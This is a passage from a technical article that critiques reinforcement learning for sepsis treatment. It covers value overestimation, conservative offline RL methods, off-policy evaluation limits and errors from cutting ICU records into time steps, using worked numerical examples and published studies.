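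The winning score of 0.881 is also suspiciously high. The test patients had about 9.6 steps each, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a policy that saved everyone would score roughly 0.92 if stays kept their length. A score of 0.881 would correspond to a mortality of about 2%, whereas 15.2% of these patients died. Pei and colleagues say explicitly that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality, but the conversion is still a useful check on whether the score is plausible.

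They acknowledge several reasons for caution. The effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the estimated behaviour policy. To control the weights, they limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47–48% of the ratios for their eight-candidate policies. Clipping makes an estimate steadier but biases it, since a patient whose doctors chose something the policy would almost never choose gets too much weight. Their confidence intervals also omit the variation from retraining the models.

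The numerical parts of the system were refitted at a second hospital, in Beijing, where the evaluation covered only the vasopressor dose, on 571 patients. The system's advantage over the doctors shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data there are compatible with no improvement.

Gottesman and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers evaluate policies that stay close to what doctors do and allow several treatments in each state, because more patients then count towards the estimate. Pei and colleagues' design follows this advice fairly closely. When they departed from it by dropping the language model's proposals and letting the selection network choose freely among all 25 treatments, the policy's fitted Q value was about the same. But the limit now changed 91.8% of the ratios, which means the records contained far less evidence about this policy.

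## Why do policies recommend doses that the data cannot support?

A learning algorithm that can choose any of the 25 treatments often recommends ones that doctors rarely or never gave to similar patients. It selects the treatment with the highest estimated value, and estimates based on few records are the most likely to be far too high, so these treatments can rank highest without being especially good.

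Distribution shift can therefore arise within a single hospital's data. The patients are the same, but the policy recommends different treatments from those the doctors gave, and these lead to different patient conditions. The support of the data is the set of combinations of state and treatment that occur often enough for researchers to estimate their outcomes. Treatments outside the support are called "out-of-distribution".

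### The best of 25 noisy estimates

Suppose that 25 treatments are equally good for patients in one state. Each has a true value of 60 on the scale from −100 to +100, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. No single treatment is overestimated on average, but the Bellman equation uses the maximum estimate, which belongs to the treatment with the highest error. The highest of 25 such errors is on average about 1.97 standard deviations above zero, so the maximum estimate is on average about 70, ten points too high.

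With only two treatments, the excess would be about 2.8 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) cites a similar result for errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $m$ treatments and discount factor $\gamma$, the overestimate can reach

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

Before discounting, this is a third of $\epsilon$ for two treatments and 92% of it for 25.

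Assuming a standard deviation of 5 is optimistic for sepsis records. If 80% of patients survive, a single outcome of +100 or −100 has a standard deviation of 80, and it takes 256 patients to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 5. The AI Clinician's training data contain only about ten steps per combination of its 750 states and 25 treatments. The errors in its Q-values are smaller than this comparison suggests, because the Q-values also draw on later states that many patients share. But doctors' choices are so uneven that many combinations have far fewer than ten records.

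### How the error spreads

Each Q-value depends on the best Q-value at the next step, so an overestimate at four o'clock also inflates the estimates for noon. In the example, a noon treatment that leads to the overrated state has a true value of about 59 and an estimated value of about 69. If the estimates for all 25 noon treatments are inflated this way and each also has a new random error, the highest estimate is about 20 points too high. One step earlier, the overestimate is about 29 points. After 18 steps it would be about 160, more than the highest reward a patient can earn.

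The values in a table like the AI Clinician's are averages of real rewards, so they stay between −100 and 100, but a neural network's estimates have no such limit. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how value estimates can explode after many updates, and how the inflated targets also raise the estimates for treatments that are in the data.

Networks also return Q-values for treatments that no doctor gave in a certain state, extrapolating from other patients or doses. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error. In a video game, an algorithm that overrated an action would try it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Hospital records contain no result for a treatment that nobody gave in that state, so nothing corrects the estimate.

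Raghu's group used a second network to guard against overestimation, but according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the common version of this technique removes only part of the bias. The second network also cannot supply missing evidence, because both networks learn from the same records. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that giving some records more weight cannot reconstruct a combination of state and treatment that is absent from the data.

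### The sickest patients and the strangest doses

This overestimation affects very sick patients most, because there are few of them and they differ more from each other. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) links it to patients with high SOFA scores, the group for whom Raghu's policy had already looked unreliable.

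In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained 25 networks on different random samples of MIMIC-III patients and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. Uncertainty was higher for patients who died than for survivors. It rose as death approached and fell as survivors neared discharge. They attribute this pattern to the rarity of near-death states and the many ways in which a septic patient can deteriorate. The networks also disagreed more about patients whose measurements were unusual in the data.

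Extrapolation can also produce unusual doses. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) warns of excessive dosages and abrupt changes. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example among several policies trained in a simulator built from MIMIC-III records. One policy, which had no constraint keeping it close to the recorded treatments, agreed with doctors in about 0.004% of steps. Its fluid dose changed by an average of 167,000 from one step to the next, compared with 648 for the doctors. If the unit is millilitres, as the doctors' figure suggests, the average change was 167 litres. The simulator predicts what happens next from the most similar past cases, however dissimilar they are, so it cannot show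 that a dose is absurd.

### Restricting the choice

The simplest remedy is to take the maximum only over treatments that doctors gave in that state. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded combinations, the last term of the Bellman equation becomes

$$\max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

The AI Clinician and the ICU-Sepsis simulator both use versions of this rule, with a minimum count.

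Counting doesn't work when a network takes the measurements directly, because no two patients have exactly the same measurements. Batch-constrained Q-learning therefore trains a second model to estimate how likely doctors are to choose each treatment. In the version for discrete treatments in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the policy considers only treatments whose estimated probability exceeds a set fraction of the highest one. If the fraction is 0.3 and the most likely treatment has a probability of 40%, the policy excludes every treatment below 12%.

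*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* proves that a restricted policy of this kind does at least as well as the one that generated the data, provided that each action always has the same result. In patients, the same treatment can have different results. A treatment that ten patients received may pass the filter, but by the same calculation, their average outcome has a standard error of about 25 points.

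Researchers can also give the policy fewer treatments to choose from. Nanayakkara's group used three levels of each drug instead of five, leaving nine combinations with more records for each. With the same error of 5 points per estimate, the expected overestimate falls from about 10 points to 7.4. The group also shortened the time step to one hour and argues that finer dose levels matter less when the next decision is only an hour away.

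### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning keeps all the treatments but adds a penalty for high Q-values without support. Kaushik and colleagues use this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q_\theta(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big] + L_{\mathrm{DDQN}}(\theta)$$

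The last term is the ordinary Q-network loss, and the term in square brackets is the penalty. The penalty's first part depends mainly on the highest Q-value in the state, so training pushes that value down. Its second part pushes up the Q-values of treatments that doctors gave. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose there are three treatments and survival is worth +15. Doctors gave the first two equally often, and both have a Q-value of 8. They never gave the third, which the network values at 12. The first part of the penalty is about 12.04 and the second is 8, so the penalty is 4.04. If the third value falls to 8, the penalty drops to 1.10. No record contains the third treatment, so the ordinary loss does not act on its value directly and does little to stop the penalty from lowering it.

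For a single recorded treatment, the bracket can also be written as

$$-\log \frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

This is the standard loss for training a network to predict which treatment the doctor chose, with the Q-values as scores. Conservative Q-learning therefore combines learning from outcomes with imitating doctors, and when $\alpha$ is very large, it only imitates them.

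The penalty can undervalue rare but useful treatments. If doctors gave a certain dose to 2% of the patients in a state, the penalty lowers that dose's value whenever the dose's share of the sum exceeds 2%, however well those patients did. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) warns that adjusting $\alpha$ may not be enough when a few treatments dominate the records. Sepsis data have this problem because doctors give no vasopressor in most time steps.

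In one of the early applications to sepsis, Kaushik's group added the penalty, with $\alpha = 0.1$, to Raghu's network and kept the same 25 treatments and rewards. They compared how often the two policies and the doctors chose each dose. In patients with SOFA scores above 15, doctors often give high vasopressor doses. The conservative policy did the same, while the plain network's choices were further from the doctors'.

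Kaushik and colleagues also offered a U-shaped mortality plot as evidence, but Gottesman and colleagues had got that kind of plot even from random dosing. Kaushik and colleagues did no off-policy evaluation, which they acknowledge as a gap. Their results show that the penalty made the policy act more like the doctors, as it was designed to, but not whether patients would benefit.

### Cloning and implicit Q-learning

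Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict what a doctor would do. It doesn't estimate Q-values, so it cannot overestimate a treatment's value. It also doesn't use outcomes, so harmful decisions influence the network as much as good ones.

Weighted cloning still imitates recorded treatments, but gives more weight to those that appear better than average for the state. The weight is usually proportional to $e^{\beta [Q(s,a) - V(s)]}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of treatment $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly these estimates affect the weight. With $\beta = 1$, a treatment estimated to be one point better than average gets about 2.7 times the weight of an average one. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses advantage-weighted regression, a method of this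 kind, and combines its output with predictions from two other models.

The weights need Q-values, and implicit Q-learning is a way to get them without ever estimating the value of an unrecorded treatment. It fits $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded treatments with an uneven squared error:

$$L_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the recorded treatment's value is below $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise. When $\tau$ is 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and $V(s)$ is an ordinary average. A higher $\tau$ penalizes setting $V(s)$ too low more heavily. If three equally common treatments have values of 40, 60 and 80, then $V(s)$ is 60 for $\tau = 0.5$, about 74.5 for $\tau = 0.9$ and about 79.4 for $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ rises towards 1, $V(s)$ approaches the best recorded value. The method then uses $r + \gamma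 V(s')$ as the target for the previous step, so it never takes a maximum over all 25 treatments.

This prevents extrapolation to treatments absent from the records, but it does not prevent errors from small samples. If the treatment with an estimated value of 80 looks good only because a few patients did well by chance, a high $\tau$ still moves $V(s)$ towards 80.

### Making uncertainty count against a treatment

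Nanayakkara and colleagues use their 25 networks in the recommendation itself. Each treatment gets a score:

$$P(s,a) = \beta\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde{Q}(s,a)\big) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value estimate, which the softmax function rescales so that the values of all treatments add up to 1. $G$ is the probability of the treatment under a model that imitates the doctors, and $u$ is the uncertainty. The doctor using the system sets $\beta$ and $\lambda$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the system recommends the treatment with the highest estimated value, and with both at zero it only imitates the doctors.

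In an invented example, treatment A has a rescaled value of 0.30, a clone probability of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.20. For treatment B, these numbers are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.02. The system would recommend A based on value alone, but with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.5, A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.315, so it recommends B.

The score makes the compromise visible, but no calculation shows which setting is best for patients. The uncertainty reflects only how much the networks' estimates differ, which they do where records are scarce. If sicker patients systematically received a certain drug and the records omit the reason, all 25 networks can produce the same wrong value. Nanayakkara and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their policy would produce better outcomes than doctors.

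### Keeping later states within the data

A policy can choose a common treatment at every step and still bring a patient into a state that is rare in the data. For example, more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours is a common dose, but a patient who receives it 18 times in a row gets at least 9.5 litres in three days, and the records may contain very few patients in that condition. Yan and colleagues argue that conservative Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because it penalises unusual treatments but doesn't control which states follow.

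Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning, draws a boundary around the combinations of state and treatment that are common in the data. They call this boundary the guardian. In their experiments they estimated how densely the records cover each region and excluded the sparsest. The policy then learns in a simulator under constraints:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^\pi \le \bar{c}_g, \quad V_{c_j}^\pi \le \bar{c}_j$$

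$V_r^\pi$ is the expected reward, and $V_g^\pi$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the boundary. $V_g^\pi$ must stay below a threshold, so the constraint covers the whole course of treatment. The remaining constraints limit how often oxygen saturation falls below 92% and how often urine output falls below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with continuous doses and a reward of 1 divided by the SOFA score. They estimated mortality by simulating patients for up to 20 steps:

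| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Simulated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Constrained policy without guardian | 0.004% | undefined |
| Constrained policy with guardian | 54.9% | 1.38% |

The guardian clearly matters for policies trained in a simulator. Without it, the constrained policy's simulated histories were too unstable to give a mortality figure. For conservative Q-learning, whose treatment choices were already close to the doctors', the guardian increased agreement with the doctors but also raised simulated mortality.

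The claimed 78% reduction in deaths is much less convincing. Yan's group trained and evaluated the policy with the same kind of simulator, which predicts a patient's next state from similar cases in the same hospital's records. A policy that benefits from the simulator's mistakes during training will probably benefit from them again in the evaluation. The state has only 13 variables and omits both lactate and blood pressure, so the policy doses vasopressors without the blood pressure readings that doctors mainly use to adjust them.

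The paper also proves that, with enough data, a policy that meets the constraints will stay within the support with high probability for a chosen number of steps. The proof uses a polynomial boundary, which the experiments approximate with density estimates. Even an exact guarantee would only mean that the records contain similar patients who received similar treatment, and it wouldn't remove confounding.

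*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* applies a related density penalty to weaning patients off devices that support circulation, and reports a 28% higher reward than other offline methods.

### Distance as a penalty

Geometric pessimism, which Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds to implicit Q-learning, is cheaper to compute. Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are the patient's measurements and the treatment. The method calculates the mean distance $\tilde{U}$ from this point to its ten nearest neighbours and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

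$$r_{\mathrm{geo}} = r - \lambda \max(0, U), \qquad U = \frac{\tilde{U} - d_0}{\sigma}$$

The threshold $d_0$ exempts the 30% of records with the closest neighbours from the penalty, and $\sigma$ measures the typical spread of the distances. The weight $\lambda$ also grows with $U$. At $U = 1$ the penalty is 1.25 times a base amount, and at $U = 3$ it is almost 4.9 times that amount.

On MIMIC-III, the penalised policy agreed with doctors in 64.2% of steps, compared with 68.7% for ordinary implicit Q-learning. In the last few steps of each stay, it agreed more often than the ordinary version, at 86.4% against 75.0%. Wanjari also reports that the Q-value of the policy's treatment was on average 0.0138 higher than that of the doctor's with the penalty, and 0.0169 lower without it. He interprets this as a sign that only the penalised policy improves on doctors.

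These numbers are weak evidence. The Q-values come from the same training that produced the policy, and their reliability is in question. The two methods also use different rewards, so their Q-values are not on quite the same scale. Agreement in the last steps includes patients who died, and Wanjari did not estimate survival.

The algorithm also differs from the method its proof justifies. Wanjari proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance to the nearest record gives a cautious estimate for treatments outside the data. But the algorithm calculates penalties only for treatments in the data, where that distance is zero. In practice, it lowers the reward for rare treatments that doctors gave. For an unusual patient, almost any treatment gets a similar penalty, so the penalty does little to help choose between doses for the sickest patients.

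### The price of staying close to doctors

Each of these methods has a setting that controls how far the policy may move from past practice. Staying close makes the policy easier to evaluate because more records match it. If agreement at each step were independent, a policy with 90.9% agreement would match all 18 steps of a long record for about 18% of patients. At 54.9%, the share would be about 0.002%, or less than one of Yan's 18,923 stays. The policy with the best simulated mortality is therefore the hardest to evaluate from the records.

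A policy that always does what doctors do cannot save more patients than they do. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* notes that suboptimal decisions can dominate medical records, and a policy that copies those records repeats them. Suppose that 90% of doctors give too much fluid in a certain state and 10% give less. A policy trained to imitate them will mostly recommend too much. Batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning can learn to prefer the smaller dose if the 10% includes enough patients for a reasonable estimate and the filter on rare actions doesn't exclude it. If no doctor ever gave less, none of these methods can learn that less is better. Yan and colleagues concede that their conservative approach may keep it from discovering new treatment strategies.

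Researchers disagree about whether close agreement with doctors' treatment decisions is a good sign. Kaushik and colleagues present it as evidence that their policy works well in critically ill patients, while Wanjari treats somewhat lower agreement as evidence of active improvement. Neither interpretation is secure without reliable outcome estimates.

Disagreements between a policy and doctors can be hard to interpret. In patients close to death, the policy of Nanayakkara's group consistently recommended vasopressors, but doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Doctors may be undertreating these patients, but Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures. Their training data did not include these decisions. A policy cloned from the doctors' actions would therefore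 learn to withhold the drugs from similar patients who still want treatment, while a policy that follows the Q-values would recommend them for patients whose families have already decided to stop.

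## How does cutting records into time steps mislead a policy?

The learning methods described so far assume that the data pair each treatment with the patient's condition when the doctor chose it. Most sepsis studies don't quite meet this assumption, because researchers cut each record into steps of several hours. This erases the order of events within a step, so a state can include the effects of the treatment it is paired with.

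### From chart to table

An intensive-care record is a list of events at irregular times. Blood pressure may appear every few minutes and lactate every few hours. A nurse may change the norepinephrine rate three times in an hour and then leave it alone all night. A Markov decision process in its usual form needs a regular sequence of states and treatments. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe the usual conversion. If a record starts at time $t_0$ and each step lasts $\Delta t$, the boundaries between steps are

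$$t_k = t_0 + k\,\Delta t, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Step $k$ contains everything from $t_k$ up to $t_{k+1}$. Researchers typically average the measurements within it, add up the fluid and take the highest vasopressor dose. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, two used one-hour steps and one compared both.

The length of the step also affects which level a dose falls into. Sun and Tang define their fluid levels per hour, so half a litre given in twenty minutes falls into the highest of five levels if the step lasts one hour, but the middle level if it lasts four. With four-hour steps, this rapid infusion is recorded the same way as half a litre dripped in over the whole four hours.

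### How the effect gets into the state

In an invented example, a patient's mean arterial pressure is 58 mm Hg at 12:30 and 60 at 1:15. Her doctor starts norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and the next two readings are 72 and 74. The usual method averages the readings from noon to four o'clock and pairs the result, 66, with the norepinephrine. The doctor chose the drug after seeing pressures below the guideline target of 65, but in the averaged data the patient's pressure appears to have been above the target already.

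Luo's team removed the fluid given in the current four hours from the state variables because it belongs to the treatment. This is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, because the average blood pressure would still include any readings that the fluid had already raised.

The error also groups patients by how well the drug worked. Suppose 200 patients have a pressure of about 59, and a random half get norepinephrine. It works in 80 of those 100, raising their window average to 66, and fails in the other 20, whose average stays at 59. Another 100 patients have a steady pressure of 66 and don't get the drug.

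| Pressure at the decision | Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Window average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Norepinephrine, works | 80 | 8 | 66 |
| 59 | Norepinephrine, fails | 20 | 10 | 59 |
| 59 | None | 100 | 30 | 59 |
| 66 | None | 100 | 12 | 66 |

At a true pressure of 59, 18% of patients treated with norepinephrine die, compared with 30% of untreated patients, so the drug helps. But when an algorithm is given only the window averages, the treated patients at an average of 59 are just the 20 in whom the drug failed, and half of them die. The drug therefore looks harmful at low pressure, and the algorithm undertreats these patients. At an average of 66, treated patients die slightly less often than untreated ones (10% against 12%), so the algorithm recommends the drug for patients whose pressure is fine. Both errors occur even though the example has no confounding and no shortage of data.

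### Four papers in five

Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo investigated this misalignment in *Off by a beat*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they reviewed earlier papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis and found that 80%, including their own earlier work, had paired states and treatments in the flawed way. Tang began to suspect the preprocessing after working on a sepsis paper as a graduate student in 2020.

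The team then tested how the error affects a policy in simulations based on real clinical data. Emory University reports that policies learned from misaligned data would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Such a policy did not change mortality in the simulations, but mortality fell by 8–10% when the error was removed.

The university does not say whether the 8–10% reduction in mortality is relative or in percentage points. If 15% of patients die under ordinary care, a relative reduction would leave mortality at about 13.5–13.8%, while a drop in percentage points would leave it at 5–7%. Either way, the figure comes from simulated patients. The comparison between the two policies is more informative than the size of the benefit, because the same kind of simulation produced both results.

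The misalignment went unnoticed for years because researchers usually prepare their test data the same way as their training data. The policy learned from the invented table gives norepinephrine at an average of 66 and withholds it at 59. Weighted importance sampling on the same misaligned table estimates that 18% of patients would die under this policy, compared with 20% in the records. The estimate leaves out the 20 patients in whom the drug failed, because their doctors gave norepinephrine at an average of 59, where the policy withholds it.

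At the bedside, the policy would receive the pressure before treatment. It would withhold the drug from all 200 patients who need it and give it to the 100 who don't. If the drug has no effect on those 100, 72 of the 300 patients would die, or 24%. Under a policy learned from the correct pairs, the 200 would be treated and 48 patients would die, or 16%. The test therefore predicts a small improvement for a policy under which more patients would die than died under the doctors. More records would not correct the estimate, and neither would a second estimator, since fitted Q evaluation gives the same 18% on this table.

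### Pairing the treatment with the window before it

The remedy that Tang and his co-authors propose is to shift the treatments back by one step. A state that summarises the measurements up to noon is then paired with the treatment given between noon and four o'clock. Sun and Tang already use this shifted alignment. In their notation, the patient's state $s_k$ and the treatment $a_k$ come from consecutive windows:

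$$s_k \text{ from measurements before } t_{k+1}, \qquad a_k \text{ from treatments in } [t_{k+1}, t_{k+2})$$

The state can no longer contain the effects of the treatment paired with it. It also matches the data a live system would have at noon. The change takes little work, because it only re-indexes a table researchers have already built.

However, the state may now be too old. Suppose the patient in the first example had an average pressure of 70 between eight o'clock and noon. The shifted alignment pairs this 70 with the norepinephrine that her doctor started after one o'clock. The readings of 58 and 60, which prompted the decision, belong to the next state, whose average is 66. In the table, the doctor appears to have given norepinephrine to a patient with normal blood pressure, whose pressure then fell by four points. A model trained on many such cases could learn to predict that vasopressors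 lower blood pressure.

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They used MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin, whose nurses and doctors adjust the dose to the blood glucose level. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high reading was followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. When they cut the records into steps and applied the shifted alignment, more than 70% of pairs were reversed, because the reading and the response fell into the same step. The share was high even with one-hour steps and grew as the steps got longer.

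A rough calculation supports this. If a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, a response 14 minutes later has a 77% chance (1 − 14/60) of falling in the same one-hour step and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour step. The delay for vasopressors was not measured in these studies, but it is probably also short, because nurses often adjust norepinephrine while watching a continuous blood pressure reading. Fluid may be less affected if doctors order it over several hours.

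The steps distorted the insulin data in two other ways. Averaging hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, since a high and a low reading in the same step can average to a normal value. Blood pressure readings of 45 and 85 likewise average to 65, which is the target. Many steps also contained two or more separate dose changes, which the table merges into a single decision that doesn't match any actually made.

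The shifted alignment is still better than the usual pairing, because a policy used at the bedside will also have to work from outdated states but will never have information from the future. Even with the shift, though, the policy may learn distorted treatment effects, and the distortion is likely to be worst for the fast decisions that matter most when a patient deteriorates.

### Would shorter steps help?

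Researchers had questioned the four-hour step before Sun and Tang compared it with alternatives. Sun and Tang cite a 2018 theoretical paper in which Schulam and Saria showed that discretising time can bias what a policy learns, and a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues in which one-hour steps significantly changed the learned policy. Sun and Tang compare steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9% of which ended in death.

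For each step length, they trained a recurrent network to summarise the patient's history by reading the measurements in sequence. They then learned policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, which excludes treatments doctors rarely chose. In the more reliable version, they estimated the doctors' choices from the most similar patient states and kept this estimate fixed during training.

A policy that decides every hour is difficult to compare with one that decides every eight hours, because their test data differ. Sun and Tang therefore translated each policy to every other step length. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its choice for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they repeated its first choice for the whole window, because four-hour data contain no measurements from within the window to base a second choice on.

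The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the evaluation did not discount it, so a policy's value can be read as its estimated survival percentage. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.09.

| Step length of the policy | Value on one-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90) | 48 | 94.87 (92.66 to 96.90) | 163 |
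| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12 to 97.98) | 47 | 94.87 (92.65 to 96.80) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03 to 99.39) | 26 | 94.92 (92.53 to 96.73) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60 to 96.42) | 50 | 94.37 (92.02 to 96.30) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one- and two-hour steps had the best overall performance and stability, but their results only weakly support this. All the intervals within each column overlap heavily, and only one of the eight lies entirely above the doctors' value, by 0.03 points. The four-hour policy has the highest value on one-hour data, but the effective sample size of 26 is too small for that estimate to be reliable. Some of the fitted Q values that they report as a second check lie outside their own confidence intervals, so these intervals cannot show which step length is best.

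Policies with steps of one, two and four hours are almost indistinguishable when tested on four-hour data, partly because the shorter-step policies are translated into four-hour steps for the test. A one-hour policy could be better because it can react to falling blood pressure at one o'clock, but the test only uses its choice at noon.

Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because they add decisions on which the policy and the doctor can differ. A record can last up to 80 hours, which makes ten eight-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. The test set contains about 2,750 stays. For the policies in the table, the effective sample size on one-hour data was at most 50, under 2% of these stays. On eight-hour data, it was above 300 for the same type of policy. Short steps therefore distort the patient's course less than long ones but leave few patients to evaluate the policy on.

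Sun and Tang acknowledge other limits. They chose the minimum effective sample sizes by hand, and they kept only stays of at least eight hours so that every step length had the same patients. Their policies' doses also differ substantially from the doctors', which may limit the policies' clinical use. The study shows that the choice of a four-hour step has consequences, but it cannot determine which length is best for patients.

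### A policy trained for the wrong rhythm

A live system may have to give advice at times that don't match its training data. Frost and colleagues tested this in two simulations, neither of sepsis, where they could let the policies act and count the results. One was a gridworld, a simple computer game in which the player has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The other simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, using software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for testing insulin algorithms.

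The diabetes simulator advances in ten-minute steps. Frost and colleagues changed it so that each insulin decision lasted a random time between ten minutes and two hours. They trained a fairly competent policy to act as the clinician and recorded ten million simulated steps. They then made one version of the data with the original timing, one that treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and others with steps of two and four hours. The two- and four-hour versions used the shifted alignment, so the results do not depend on the error that Tang and his co-authors corrected.

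They then trained behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning 50 times each on every version, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used for training. With the original timing, both Q-learning methods did clearly better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same methods with the original timing. Two-hour steps were less harmful, but the policies trained on them still didn't beat the clinician.

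Very short steps did not solve the problem either. The ten-minute version kept the order of events, but it turned a two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions. A policy trained on it learns that it can correct a dose ten minutes later, which is dangerous if the dose runs for two hours. With these data, only implicit Q-learning improved on the clinician, and only modestly. The policies did worse than expected even when they could decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate over so many decisions and lead the policy into states that the data do not cover.

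Fitted Q evaluation detected little of this. For policies trained on the two- and four-hour data, it predicted 1.5 to 3 times the returns they achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate. The method worked in principle, but it learned from the same distorted table as the policies, as in the misaligned sepsis data.

The size of these effects does not carry over to sepsis. In the simulator, decisions lasted 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour step merged about four of them, and septic patients' doses may change more or less often. Decisions also came at random times, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Frost and colleagues add that their simulator has only a few variables, which may make it more sensitive to lost information than a sepsis model with dozens. The mechanism does carry over, because it depends on when decisions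 and measurements are made, not on the disease. If a policy learns from four-hour averages and is then queried at other times, it receives states and controls doses unlike those in its training data.

To avoid fixed steps, Frost and colleagues recommend a semi-Markov decision process, which keeps the real time between decisions. If decision $k$ lasts $\Delta t_k$, the target for its Q-value becomes

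$$Q(s_k,a_k) \;\leftarrow\; r_k + \gamma^{\Delta t_k}\, V(s_{k+1})$$

Here $r_k$ is the discounted reward collected while the decision lasts, and $s_{k+1}$ is the patient's state at the next decision. A twenty-minute dose and a four-hour dose are then different events with different discounts. Few studies model time this way. Among 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, Frost and colleagues found 43 that had resampled their data into regular steps and only one that explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

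The approach requires researchers to define what counts as a decision. A change in the norepinephrine rate is easy to find in a record, but when a doctor checks the monitor and deliberately keeps the rate the same, the record may not show that decision. If the data contain only the changes, the policy never learns from the times when waiting was right.

### What a developer has to check

For every recorded treatment, a developer has to establish what the doctor could have known when choosing it. Averaging is only one way that later information can enter the recorded state. A laboratory may date a lactate value to when a nurse took the blood, although the result reached the doctor an hour later. Nurses sometimes enter observations after the fact. Filling a gap by drawing a line between an earlier and a later reading also uses future information, while carrying the earlier reading forward does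 not. A developer can check for these problems by replaying old records in the order in which entries became available, stopping at each decision and rebuilding the state from what had arrived by then. If this state differs from the one in the training table, the table contains information that a live system will not have.

The developer also has to know how often the live system will be asked for advice and how long each dose will run before the next request. The AI Clinician's fluid doses are totals for four hours. Suppose a hospital queries such a policy every hour, the policy recommends 350 millilitres every time, and staff give the full amount. The patient then receives 1.4 litres in four hours, four times the intended amount. Dividing each dose by four would correct the total, but the policy would still choose hourly doses using Q-values that assume each treatment lasts four hours.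 The evaluation therefore has to use the same timing as the ward, including the irregular requests that come when a patient suddenly gets worse.

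## What happens when a policy moves to another hospital, department or year?

Even a policy learned from correctly timed records reflects only the hospitals and period those records came from. A hospital that installed the AI Clinician today would get advice based on patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. How well that advice suits its own patients depends on what has changed, and some changes are much easier to notice than others.

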